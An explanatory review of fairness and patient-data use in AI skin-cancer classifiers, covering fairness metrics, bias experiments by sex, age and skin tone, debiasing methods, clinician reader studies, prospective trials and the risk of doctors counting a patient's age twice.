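Discussions of fairness often merge three questions: whether a group is scarce in the training data, whether the model is less accurate for that group, and whether patient data change the difference. A group can be scarce and still receive accurate diagnoses. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* cites a study by Sies and colleagues of a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 dermoscopic images, mostly from men. On a balanced test set, the classifier showed no statistically significant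 difference between the sexes. In the paper's own tests, however, networks did worse on older patients even when every age group supplied the same number of training images.

### How to measure fairness

Researchers use several measures of fairness, and a model can look fair by one and unfair by another.

- Statistical parity requires the model to flag the same share of lesions in each group. The parity gap is the difference between those shares.
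- Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in each group, so that the model catches the same share of each group's cancers.
- The average odds difference is the mean of two gaps, one in sensitivity and one in the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless lesions that the model flags.
- Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy in the group where it does worst.

Statistical parity can be the wrong aim when disease rates differ. In an invented example, a clinic sees 1,000 lesions in older patients, 100 of them cancers, and 1,000 in younger patients, 20 of them cancers. A perfect model refers 120 patients. The last column shows the result if the clinic still refers 120 patients but at equal rates in both groups.

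| Group | Cancers | Referrals by a perfect model | Referrals at equal rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older, 1,000 lesions | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Younger, 1,000 lesions | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The perfect model has a parity gap of 8 percentage points and a sensitivity of 100% in both groups. Equal referral rates close the gap, but the clinic then misses at least 40 cancers in older patients and refers at least 40 healthy younger patients. Equal rates make more sense when the recorded disease rates are wrong, for instance because doctors have overlooked cancers in one group.

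The other measures have weaknesses too. Equal opportunity does not account for false alarms. The average odds difference averages the gaps in sensitivity and false-alarm rate, which can cancel out. If a model's sensitivity is 10 points higher for men and its false-alarm rate is 10 points lower for men, it serves men better in both respects, yet the average is zero. Any measure based on a gap also improves when results get worse for the better-served group. If accuracy falls from 90% in one group and 80% in the other to 78% in both, the gap disappears even though both groups are worse off. Only worst-group accuracy, which falls from 80% to 78%, reflects the harm.

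### Skewing the training data by sex and age

Researchers can check whether a group's scarcity in the training data causes an accuracy gap by training the same network on different mixtures of patients and testing it on a balanced set. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, using smartphone photographs of 1,179 lesions from PAD-UFES-20. Their training sets contained 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. Each test set had 104 patients, made up of 26 women with cancer, 26 women without, and the same numbers of men. They tested two models, a ResNet-50 network that used only the images and a logistic regression that used ten measured features such as asymmetry and colour.

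The proportion of women in the training data had no statistically significant effect on either the network or the logistic regression. Averaged over all five proportions, the network did better on men than on women, with an AUC of 0.758 compared with 0.716 and an accuracy of 68.7% compared with 65.0%. The logistic regression showed no significant difference between the sexes.

Pedersen and colleagues found the network's AUC gap of 0.042 between men and women statistically significant, but they treated 50 training runs as independent results. All 50 runs used the same two test sets, so the gap is based on about 100 men and 100 women. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a margin of error of about 0.14. The men in these test sets may have had lesions that were easier to diagnose.

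Results on dermoscopic images also conflict. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study of the ISIC 2017 images in which the most accurate model had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.77 for women, unlike the commercial classifier that Sies and colleagues tested.

*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* describes a larger experiment on dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive. Removing duplicates and repeated images of the same patient left 35,884 lesions. The team built training sets with seven different ratios of men to women using linear programming, which finds the largest selection that meets a set of constraints. Each set had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and a similar spread of ages. The team repeated every experiment with five random selections.

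An ordinary image-only network did better on men when at least 75% of the training patients were men. It did about equally well on both sexes when the training set was balanced or contained 75% or 95% women, and better on women only when the training set contained no men. The team suggests that the networks overfit to visual cues specific to men. They published the results for each sex as plots and ran no significance tests, so small differences between the curves are weak evidence of a real difference.

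The pattern for age was more stable. The team built training sets with mostly younger patients, mostly older patients, or equal numbers in five age groups. With all three, the AUC was highest for patients aged 50 or under and tended to fall with age. Older skin has more wrinkles and pigment changes, which may hide the signs of cancer. The training sets also differed in size, from 2,348 images in the older set to 4,740 in the younger one, so differences in accuracy between the three sets partly reflect the amount of data. But size does not explain why the networks did badly on the oldest patients with every training set. The networks were also most accurate for patients aged 50 or under on smartphone images from PAD-UFES-20.

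### Adversarial training

One proposed remedy is adversarial training, which removes information about a patient's group, such as sex, from the image features. A second classifier learns to predict sex from these features, and the image network is penalized whenever the prediction is correct. Over many rounds, the image network should learn features that help with the diagnosis but do not reveal the patient's sex.

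Adversarial training had limited benefit in the ISIC experiment. The team reported that it reduced the gap between the sexes when the training patients were mostly women, but with other mixtures the network was often still more accurate for men. With 95% women, the ordinary network was already about equally accurate for both sexes. With 100% women, adversarial training appeared to remove a gap, but something else must have caused that improvement, because a classifier cannot learn to tell the sexes apart from images of only one. The team had also built the adversarial model in different software from the other two models, which could have affected the results.

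A related method also trains the network to predict the patient's sex, in the hope that this produces more general features. When 95% of the training set were men, the sex predictor gave "male" almost every time. Its Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, from 0 for perfect to 1 for the worst possible) was 0.001 for men and 0.959 for women. Methods that depend on predicting a patient's group therefore fail when that group is rare in the training data, which is also when they are most needed.

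### Correcting models that use patient data

Rocha and Krohling tested remedies on models that combine images with patient data. A ResNet-50 first estimated the probability that each lesion was malignant, and a second classifier then received this probability along with the patient data, including sex. They used smartphone images from PAD-UFES-20 and dermoscopic images from MIDAS and HIBA, a dataset from a hospital in Buenos Aires.

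They compared three kinds of correction, separately and in combination. Resampling changes the training data until sex and diagnosis are statistically independent. Of the 1,179 lesions in the PAD-UFES-20 selection used in the ISIC experiment, 599 were from women and 833 were malignant. If sex and diagnosis were independent, about 423 of the women's lesions would be malignant (599 × 833 / 1,179). The actual number was 401, so resampling would add 22. The adversarial correction rebuilds the patient data and image probability in a form that should not reveal sex.

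Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its scores. It looks for new scores that stay close to the old ones while the average in each group comes close to a common target. The solution has a simple form:

new score = (old score − group constant) / γ, limited to between 0 and 1

The group constant moves every score in that group up or down, much like using different cutoffs for men and women. The constant γ controls how sharply the new scores separate. The method is explicitly designed to equalize average scores, so a smaller parity gap shows that it works as intended but doesn't show that diagnosis has become fairer.

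The table gives the results for sex with a small neural network as the second classifier.

| Dataset and correction | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PAD-UFES-20, none | 83.7% | 0.095 | 0.083 |
| PAD-UFES-20, resampling | 84.1% | 0.103 | 0.098 |
| PAD-UFES-20, adversarial | 83.5% | 0.111 | 0.096 |
| PAD-UFES-20, post-processing | 81.8% | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| HIBA, none | 83.9% | 0.163 | 0.137 |
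| HIBA, resampling | 83.5% | 0.159 | 0.123 |
| HIBA, adversarial | 82.3% | 0.159 | 0.093 |
| HIBA, post-processing | 79.2% | 0.005 | 0.086 |
| MIDAS, none | 68.9% | 0.132 | 0.053 |
| MIDAS, resampling | 69.0% | 0.142 | 0.057 |
| MIDAS, adversarial | 67.8% | 0.112 | 0.087 |
| MIDAS, post-processing | 69.3% | 0.007 | 0.085 |

Resampling and adversarial training barely changed the parity gap. Post-processing almost eliminated it on all three datasets, but lowered balanced accuracy by 1.9 points on PAD-UFES-20 and 4.7 points on HIBA.

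The near-zero parity gap on PAD-UFES-20 is probably too small. In the selection of 1,179 lesions, 74.5% of men's lesions and 66.9% of women's were malignant, so a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of about 0.075. Rocha and Krohling selected their images somewhat differently, but most of their initial gap of 0.095 may reflect this difference in disease rates. To reach a gap of 0.002, the model has to flag too few of the men's lesions, too many of the women's, or both. The fall in the sensitivity gap from 0.083 to 0.026 is better evidence of an improvement, because sensitivity is measured only in patients who have cancer.

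Post-processing helped less in the dermoscopic datasets. On HIBA, the sensitivity gap shrank but the average odds difference stayed at 0.079. If the gaps in sensitivity and false alarms ran in the same direction, the false-alarm gap must have grown from about 2 to 7 points. On MIDAS, the sensitivity gap rose from 0.053 to 0.085, so equal referral rates did not bring equal sensitivity. However, if a sixth of the MIDAS lesions were in the test set, it contained about 40 cancers for each sex, and a single cancer could account for most of the increase.

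Rocha and Krohling also ranked the methods by a combined score, and a method that included post-processing came first on every dataset. The score counts statistical parity and the ratio of the two referral rates as separate criteria, which favours a method designed to equalize those rates. According to the paper's abstract, a nearest-neighbour classifier produced the best HIBA result, but the paper's tables show that the neural network did.

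### Whether patient data cause the gaps

The experiment by Rocha and Krohling has no image-only comparison. Even the uncorrected model receives the patient data, so its sensitivity gaps of 5 to 14 points could come from the images, the patient data or both. Rocha and Krohling could have tested this by applying a cutoff to the ResNet-50 probabilities they already had and calculating the same gaps. The two experiments with skewed training data show that gaps can arise from images alone, but their networks never received patient data, so they cannot show how it affects the gaps.

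A matched comparison would also need a measure other than the AUC within each group, which can miss the effect completely. If a model adds 0.4 to the log-odds of every man's lesion and nothing to a woman's, the order of the men's lesions and their AUC stay the same. But if the clinic refers everyone above 10%, a man's melanoma that scored 8% from the image alone now scores about 11.5% and is referred. Sensitivity and false alarms both rise among men. The same mechanism can lower sensitivity among young patients, whose age reduces the predicted risk. An audit therefore has to compare sensitivity and false alarms in each group at the cutoff the clinic will use.

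It is hard to predict how adding age would change the gap in sensitivity between age groups. The image-only networks in the ISIC experiment were least accurate at ranking older patients' lesions. Adding age would probably raise those patients' scores, so the model would catch more of their cancers but also flag more of their harmless lesions. The gap might then narrow, widen or reverse, depending on which group had the higher sensitivity under the image-only model at that cutoff.

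### Skin tone in the datasets

Datasets that record skin colour at all mostly use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Dermatologists developed it to describe how white skin reacts to sunlight and added types V and VI later. Types IV and V each cover a wide range of skin tones, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, so a model could be equally accurate across the six types but still less accurate for some tones within a type.

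The darkest skin types are also the least represented in the data. PAD-UFES-20 consists mostly of types I to III, and Rocha and Krohling found no patients with types V or VI in HIBA or MIDAS. They could therefore compare skin types only on the smartphone images in PAD-UFES-20, where they grouped types I to III and types IV to VI. The gap in sensitivity between the two groups fell from 0.195 to 0.084 after post-processing. Combining types IV to VI made the comparison possible, but the result gives little information about patients with type VI skin.

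Research papers often omit patients' skin tone. Pedersen and colleagues cite a review of 70 studies on skin-disease algorithms, only seven of which gave any information about skin tone in at least one dataset. Another review found that nine of 52 articles reported how many patients belonged to each skin type or race.

Researchers sometimes estimate skin tone from the photograph using the individual typology angle, a number that combines the skin's lightness and yellowness. This works poorly if the photograph shows little healthy skin, as dermoscopic close-ups often do. For this reason, Njih, Fodjo and colleagues did not measure fairness on the dermoscopic ISIC 2019 images in their paper *MIFR* (2026). Lighting and colour correction can also change the estimate.

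Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, estimated skin tone in dermoscopic images. They masked the lesion, removed hair with software and calculated the angle for each remaining pixel. They tested four image-only networks on HAM10000 and BCN20000, using either three or six skin-tone groups. The table shows the average gap between groups, in percentage points.

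| Measure | Three groups | Six groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Sensitivity | 20.9 | 28.6 |
| False-alarm rate | 13.6 | 21.8 |

These gaps are large, but their increase from three groups to six is weak evidence of hidden bias. If the researchers split each of the three groups in two, the gap in sensitivity could not shrink, because a group's sensitivity always lies between those of its two parts. Small groups also produce large gaps by chance. Paxton and colleagues acknowledge that the scarcity of dark skin in the data may make their estimates unstable, and they consider the BCN20000 results more reliable.

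Accuracy rose and fell across the range of skin tones rather than falling steadily as skin became darker, and the pattern differed between benign and malignant lesions. Paxton and colleagues therefore gave each training image its own weight, higher where the network tended to make mistakes at that skin tone. In all but one of the four networks, this reduced the accuracy gaps between skin tones more consistently than weighting whole groups did.

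Njih and colleagues used adversarial training to remove skin-tone information from a model for close-up and dermoscopic images. On images from the same sources as the training data, this step alone reduced the accuracy gap between skin types from 6.9 to 5.6 points, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 93.1% to 93.5%. Their full model, which also learned to match the two kinds of image, had mixed results on smartphone images from PAD-UFES-20. Compared with the plain version, it narrowed the accuracy gap from 20.7 to 14.1 points, but the ratio of the lowest to the highest accuracy worsened from 0.61 to 0.54. The two measures must use different breakdowns of the data, because otherwise they would together imply that the best group's accuracy was only 31%.

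### Harmless lesions on Black patients' hands and feet

The largest gap appeared in a study of acral lesions (those on the palms, soles, fingers, toes and nails). In *Dermatoscopic features and potential pitfalls of artificial intelligence–based analysis*, Mitre, Hosein and colleagues (2024) collected dermoscopic images of 249 benign pigmented acral lesions from 100 Black patients. They tested the classifier that won the 2020 ISIC competition, at a cutoff intended to catch 95% of melanomas.

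*The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a meta-analysis by Ivanovic, Popa and colleagues (2026), reports that the classifier's specificity was 4.3% on the palms and soles, 1.4% on the backs of the hands and feet, and 0% on the nails. The classifier raised a false alarm for at least 95% of the harmless lesions at these sites. In an earlier, mostly White group of patients, its specificity was 37.4%.

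Ivanovic and colleagues describe the result as evidence of racial bias in the training data. That is plausible, but the lesions compared differ in body site as well as in the patients' skin colour. Acral skin looks different under a dermatoscope. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, most general rules for reading dermoscopic images assume non-acral skin. On the palms and soles, doctors look at how the pigment follows the skin's ridges and furrows. Pigment along the ridges is a major sign of melanoma, but it also occurs in harmless pigmentation of dark skin. To separate the effects of skin colour and body site, researchers would need to test the classifier on acral lesions in White patients and on non-acral lesions in Black patients.

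The study also cannot show how many melanomas the classifier would detect in Black patients, because all the lesions were benign. It therefore cannot show whether a different cutoff would solve the problem or whether the classifier cannot distinguish melanomas from benign lesions at all.

Patient data are unlikely to be the main cause, because most networks in the winning ensemble did not use them. A body-site field might even help a model interpret pigment differently on the palms and soles, but only if the training set included enough benign and malignant acral lesions from patients with dark skin.

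### Arguments over demographic inputs

The main argument for giving a model the patient's age or sex is that risk varies with both, so ignoring them can lead to missed referrals for some patients and unnecessary surgery for others.

Leaving a field out of the patient data also does not remove that information from the image. When the team behind the ISIC experiment trained a network on equal numbers of men and women, it could predict sex from dermoscopic images with an AUC of 0.73. Its age estimates were off by 13 years on average. An image-only model can therefore still treat groups differently, in ways that are harder to detect. If sex is an input, researchers can test its effect by changing that field.

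The main argument against demographic inputs is that the disease rates in a model's training data may be wrong for the patients it is later used on, which can happen when access to care is unequal. Pedersen and colleagues warn that datasets may label some cancers in dark skin as harmless, partly because medical education relies mainly on pictures of light skin. If 1% of lesions in a group are cancers but doctors recognize only half of them, the data will show a rate of 0.5%. A model that receives skin tone as an input would then roughly halve the estimated odds of cancer for every patient in that group.

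Melanoma rates learned from few examples are unreliable even when every label is correct. If a dataset has 30 lesions from patients with type VI skin and none is a melanoma, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. A flexible model might learn that melanoma is almost impossible in these patients.

Some correction methods can also be impractical because they require the patient's group at the time of diagnosis, and clinics often do not record skin type. Njih and colleagues avoid this problem by using skin type only during training. The post-processing method that Rocha and Krohling tested, however, needs the patient's sex at diagnosis to select the right adjustment.

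Age is the strongest candidate for a model input of the three because it is strongly linked to cancer risk and nearly always recorded. This holds only if developers check sensitivity in young patients. Sex is a weaker candidate, since it added little accuracy or even reduced it in ablations on HAM10000. Skin tone is the weakest, because current datasets contain too few patients with dark skin for a model to learn how risk or appearance differs.

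A hospital can still record skin tone and use it only to audit the model, but most hospitals see too few cancers in patients with dark skin to do this well. If the model's sensitivity is near 80%, the margin of error on that estimate is about 25 percentage points either way with ten melanomas and about 8 with 100.

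## Studies with clinicians and patients

Dermatologists diagnose more accurately when they see a close-up photograph and know the patient's age, sex and lesion site, in addition to seeing a dermoscopic image. There is much less evidence that patient data help a program in the same setting. A Duke University study compared a model with and without patient records, mostly on smartphone photographs, and found almost no difference. None of the prospective results below separates the effect of patient data from that of the rest of the system.

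### Dermatologists with and without clinical information

In a reader study, doctors diagnose stored cases on a screen, so the researchers control what each doctor sees. *Man against machine* (2018) tested 58 dermatologists on 100 cases, first with only the dermoscopic image and then with clinical information and further images. *Man against machine reloaded* (2020), by Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, repeated the test with 96 dermatologists and a wider range of diagnoses. Each doctor saw the dermoscopic image first, then a close-up photograph and the patient's age, sex and lesion site. The table gives average results.

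| Study and decision | Sensitivity, dermoscopy only | Sensitivity, with more information | Specificity, dermoscopy only | Specificity, with more information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018, diagnosis | 86.6% | 88.9% | 71.3% | 75.7% |
| 2020, diagnosis | 83.8% | 90.6% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| 2020, management | 89.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

Only the gain in specificity was statistically significant in the 2018 study, but in the 2020 study the gains in both sensitivity and specificity for diagnosis were significant. The published rates imply that the 2020 test had 40 malignant or premalignant lesions and 60 benign ones, so with the extra information the average dermatologist recognized nearly three more of the 40 and raised about three fewer false alarms. For management, meaning the choice between treatment, follow-up and no action, the extra information led to about two more correct decisions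 on the 40 and made no difference to decisions on the benign lesions.

Neither study shows how much of this came from the patient's age and sex and the lesion's site, because the doctors received the photographs at the same time as those details. In the 2020 study, they also answered the second question straight after the first, so they saw the same dermoscopic image twice. A control group that received the photograph without age, sex and site would have separated these effects.

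Less experienced doctors gained more from the extra information. In the 2020 study, it raised diagnostic accuracy by 8.6 points among beginners, to 81.2%, and by 4.5 points among experts, to 88.7%. Similarly, weaker image networks tend to gain more from patient data.

The extra information also raised the dermatologists' average accuracy from below the computer's to above it. Moleanalyzer Pro, a commercial network that received only the dermoscopic images, was correct in 84.0% of cases. The dermatologists averaged 80.1% from dermoscopy alone and 85.7% with the extra information. But their lead was only 1.7 percentage points, so another set of lesions could easily have reversed it.

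### A model that did worse with more information

In a 2026 study, Anriot and colleagues gave the extra information to a model as well. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that they tested 652 physicians and PanDerm on 1,117 cases, each with a dermoscopic image, an ordinary photograph and the patient's history. There were nine possible diagnostic categories. PanDerm is a foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

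The version of PanDerm that received only dermoscopic images was correct in 72.2% of cases. The version that also received ordinary photographs and metadata was correct in 66.3%, about the same as the physicians' average of 65.9%. Physicians with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience reached 74.2%.

This drop is weak evidence against patient data. According to Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), the researchers attribute part of it to the ordinary photographs, which were more complex than those in PanDerm's training data. As in the reader studies, photographs and patient data were added together. Testing a version with dermoscopic images and patient data but no ordinary photographs would have shown which of the two additions caused the drop.

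### Showing readers the patient's other lesions

The organizers of the 2020 SIIM-ISIC competition ran a reader study alongside it. *Effect of patient-contextual skin images in human- and artificial intelligence-based diagnosis*, by Kurtansky, Primiero and colleagues, describes the results. "Patient context" meant pictures of the patient's other lesions, not age or sex. Readers judged whether one dermoscopic image showed a melanoma, then saw seven more images from the same patient and judged the first one again.

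The additional images did not help. Median sensitivity stayed at 60.0%, and median specificity fell from 86.7% to 85.7%. Some readers may have improved while others got worse, but the stable medians rule out a large general improvement.

Kurtansky and colleagues conclude that context did not improve the algorithms either, but this conclusion has less support because few of the algorithms compared a patient's lesions. The top 50 entries had AUCs between 0.943 and 0.949, mostly from judging each image separately. These scores are also hard to compare with the readers' results, since an AUC covers every cutoff and the readers worked at only one.

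The researchers acknowledge that seven images may be too few to show what is normal for a patient. The winning model of the 2024 competition did benefit from comparing lesions, but it used total-body photographs.

### Health records and smartphone images at Duke

In *Use of convolutional neural networks in skin lesion analysis*, Wong, Ratliff and colleagues (2022) compared models with and without patient data on images from Duke's dermatology clinics. Staff took all the images with smartphones or similar devices. In the main collection, 91% were ordinary wide-field photographs and 9% were dermoscopic. The team drew 69 items from the health records, including age, sex, race, earlier diagnoses, medicines, organ transplants and the number of previous dermatology visits. The models classified lesions as benign or malignant, and the team counted actinic keratosis as malignant.

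| Model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Records only | 0.688 | 71.9% | 56.5% |
| Image only | 0.788 | 78.9% | 63.8% |
| Image and records | 0.792 | 77.3% | 65.2% |

Adding the records raised the AUC by 0.004, slightly lowered sensitivity and slightly raised specificity. With 488 test images, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.04. The margin for the difference is smaller because both models were tested on the same images, but a modest benefit remains possible.

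The result contrasts with the large gains on PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian smartphone dataset. One likely reason is that the Duke records did not include symptoms such as itching or bleeding, whether the lesion had changed, or family history of skin cancer. The fusion method was also simple. Wong and colleagues froze the image network's convolutional layers and combined its features with the records in a single final layer, so a given record shifted the score by the same amount for every lesion.

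The way lesions were selected probably mattered too. Dermatologists who knew the patients had chosen every lesion for biopsy. If a doctor biopsies a mildly odd mole in a 75-year-old but only a very odd one in a 25-year-old, age will predict cancer less well among the biopsied lesions than among all lesions. Selection may also explain why the records-only model linked a heart or lung transplant with a lower risk of malignancy, even though the drugs that transplant patients take raise their risk. Wong and colleagues suggest that doctors biopsy these patients more readily and therefore remove more harmless lesions, but only 46 patients had had a transplant, so the link may be due to chance.

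Three dermatologists classified the same number of images and were correct in 77.9%, 69.9% and 71.9% of them. The image-only model was correct in 71.3%. Because this model did not use patient records, the comparison does not test whether records help a model match a dermatologist.

### Four published models on MIDAS

The MIDAS study recruited 796 patients at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic before anyone knew their diagnoses. Chiou and colleagues then ran four published models, without adjusting them, on the biopsied lesions. ADAE and HCI take dermoscopic images as input, ModelDerm takes ordinary photographs, and DeepDerm takes both.

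| Model | Measure | Earlier result | MIDAS |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ADAE | AUC for melanoma | 0.857 | 0.82 |
| ADAE | Specificity for melanoma | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| HCI | Sensitivity for malignancy | 58.7% | 58.2% |
| HCI | Specificity for malignancy | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| ModelDerm | AUC for malignancy | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| DeepDerm | Accuracy over three broad groups | 72.1% | 43.3% |

Every model did worse on at least one important measure, though not on all. ADAE's sensitivity stayed at 97%. HCI's reported accuracy over seven diagnoses rose from 80.3% to 84.2%, but the higher figure is misleading. HCI's sensitivity across the seven diagnoses was only 43.3%, which would be impossible if it had diagnosed 84% of the images correctly. The 84.2% must also count every wrong diagnosis that the model correctly ruled out.

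The treating dermatologists at Stanford did better than the three models that separated malignant from benign lesions. Their first diagnosis had a sensitivity of 78.4% and a specificity of 80.0%, compared with 46.8% and 79.0% for ModelDerm and 28.0% and 84.1% for DeepDerm. The dermatologists had examined the patients in person and could ask about their history, while the three models received a photograph. All four models misclassified every image of 27 lesions, about half of which the dermatologists judged correctly.

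ADAE, the ensemble that won the 2020 competition, is the only one of the four models that Chiou and colleagues describe as using metadata. Its AUC fell much less than ModelDerm's, but patient data may not be the reason. ADAE was trained on images from more hospitals than the other models, and only four of its 18 networks receive metadata.

The mixture of diagnoses explains only part of ADAE's loss of specificity. The program is meant to detect melanoma, but it also tends to flag basal cell carcinomas, which made up a fifth of the biopsied lesions in MIDAS. Some of its false positives were therefore cancers that needed treatment. When Chiou and colleagues limited the test to moles, melanomas and related growths, specificity was still only 17.0%.

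### ADAE in a prospective trial

*Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) reports the PROVE-AI trial, the source of ADAE's earlier results in the table. The trial enrolled 435 patients at clinics in New York and New Jersey, with 603 lesions that dermatologists had already decided to biopsy. Pathology found 95 melanomas. A staff member uploaded one dermoscopic image of each lesion with its body site and the patient's age and sex. The dermatologist estimated the probability of melanoma before and after seeing ADAE's score.

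ADAE had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.780 for the dermatologists' first estimates, 0.758 for the lesion's diameter alone and 0.649 for the patient's age alone. ADAE therefore used much more than age. The trial did not run the 14 image-only networks separately, so it did not show whether the other four improved the score. The program and the trial's images are public, so other researchers could make this comparison without recruiting more patients.

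The dermatologists' AUC rose to 0.816 after they saw the score. They said they would now skip the biopsy for 175 lesions, four of which were melanomas. Two of the four would have had further testing or short-term monitoring, and the other two only routine follow-up. These choices were hypothetical, since every patient had the biopsy anyway, and a doctor may be more willing to skip a biopsy on a questionnaire than in practice.

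The pathologists did not know ADAE's score, but they received the usual clinical information with each sample. If a patient's age or history influenced a borderline diagnosis, the reference standard would slightly favour any model that uses the same information. Two dermatologists who did not see the patient data reviewed the reports of borderline cases. This limits the problem, but the original reports could still reflect those data.

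### Other trials and authorised devices

In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) found 11 prospective studies of melanoma diagnosis from dermoscopy. Average sensitivity was 80.9% for AI and 78.6% for dermatologists, and specificity was close to 75% for both. Nine of the 11 studies included only suspicious, pigmented or mole-like lesions, so the averages may not apply to patients in general practice.

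The review covers three other trials published in 2023:

- Winkler, Blum and colleagues tested Moleanalyzer Pro with 22 dermatologists on 228 lesions, including 38 melanomas.
- Menzies and colleagues tested phone-based algorithms on 172 lesions, including 55 melanomas. Dermatologists had a sensitivity of 61.8% and a specificity of 85.5%. The algorithms had higher specificity, 94.0% and 98.3%, but the sensitivity that the review gives for comparison was lower, at 50.9%.
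- Thomas and colleagues followed DERM, a system already in use at two clinics, through 249 melanomas and 8,462 other lesions.

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues do not report whether these systems received patient data or whether any trial tested the effect of adding it, so the results are not evidence for or against using such data.

Only the first of these trials reported sensitivity and specificity for doctors working with the program. Dermatologists alone had a sensitivity of 84.2% and a specificity of 72.1%, and the program alone had 81.6% and 88.9%. Together they reached 91.9% and 83.7%. The higher sensitivity amounts to about three more melanomas detected. It also suggests that the doctors and the program missed different melanomas, as would happen if the doctors used patient information that the program lacked.

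Moleanalyzer Pro had European approval as a medical device by 2019. The version that Haenssle and colleagues tested that year classified dermoscopic images without using the patient's age, sex or lesion site. ADAE, which uses these data, is a non-commercial research program. Approval or test results for one version of a program may not apply to the next, because developers can change its inputs and training. DERM, for instance, changed versions during the study by Thomas and colleagues. A hospital that wants to know whether a device uses patient data has to check the documents for the version it is buying.

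Ivanovic and colleagues found only three randomized trials of AI in dermatology up to March 2025. One concerned acne treatment. In another, AI assistance raised non-experts' diagnostic accuracy from 43.8% to 53.9%. In the third, AI was no worse at diagnosis but was not cost-effective. A trial that compares care with and without a program cannot isolate the effect of the patient data the program uses. That would require a third group of doctors who use the same program without the patient data.

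### Counting the same fact twice

A program that uses the patient's age creates a problem for a doctor who already knows it. Let b be the log-odds of melanoma in the average patient, a the change due to this patient's age, and i the evidence from the image. The correct total is b + a + i. A doctor who starts from b + a and treats the program's a + i as new evidence arrives at:

(b + a) + (a + i) = b + 2a + i

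The two invented patients from the worked example on Bayes' rule show how large the error is. The image multiplies both patients' odds of melanoma by eight, and the average risk before the image is considered is 1.1%.

| Patient | Before the image | Correct result | Age counted twice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Young | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Old | 2% | 14% | 23% |

Double counting raises the old patient's estimated risk to about 1.6 times the true value and lowers the young patient's to less than a fifth of it. The greater danger is therefore missing a melanoma in a young patient.

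Whether a doctor counts age twice depends on how they combine the program's opinion with their own. A doctor who accepts the program's probability as the final answer counts age once. A doctor who averages the program's log-odds with their own (b + a) also counts age once, but gives the image only half its proper weight. Leaving age out of the program does not fully solve the problem, because the image also contains clues to age. A dermatologist who has examined the lesion may also count image evidence twice, because they already have much of it from the examination.

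None of the studies described here tested double counting directly. Many experiments on doctors working with AI cannot detect it because the doctors receive no patient data. For example, the systematic review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* describes an experiment by Maron and colleagues in which 12 dermatologists judged dermoscopic images without clinical data, first on their own and then with AI.

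In PROVE-AI, the dermatologists' average estimate of the probability of melanoma rose from 20% to 24% after they saw ADAE's score, although only 16% of the lesions were melanomas. The score made them better at ranking lesions but increased their average overestimate of the risk. The effect varied among the five main dermatologists, with average estimates moving closer to the true rate for three and further from it for two.

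The display may have mattered more than double counting of age. It marked the cutoff that catches 95% of melanomas, and 410 of the 603 lesions scored above it. A doctor who read "above the line" as "probably melanoma" would have overestimated the risk, whatever the patient's age. Double counting is not the most likely explanation because only four of ADAE's 18 networks receive age, so averaging would reduce its direct effect to about 22% of what it is in those four.

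If doctors are counting age twice, their estimates should rise too far for older patients and fall too far for younger ones, whereas a misleading display should raise estimates for both. Marchetti and colleagues did not publish the change in estimates by age. A direct test of the two explanations would show some doctors a score based on the image alone and others a score that includes age, then compare the doctors' calibration in young and old patients.

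A program could also reduce the risk by showing the evidence from the image and from each patient fact separately, as PRISM does. The doctor could then see that the score already includes the patient's age.
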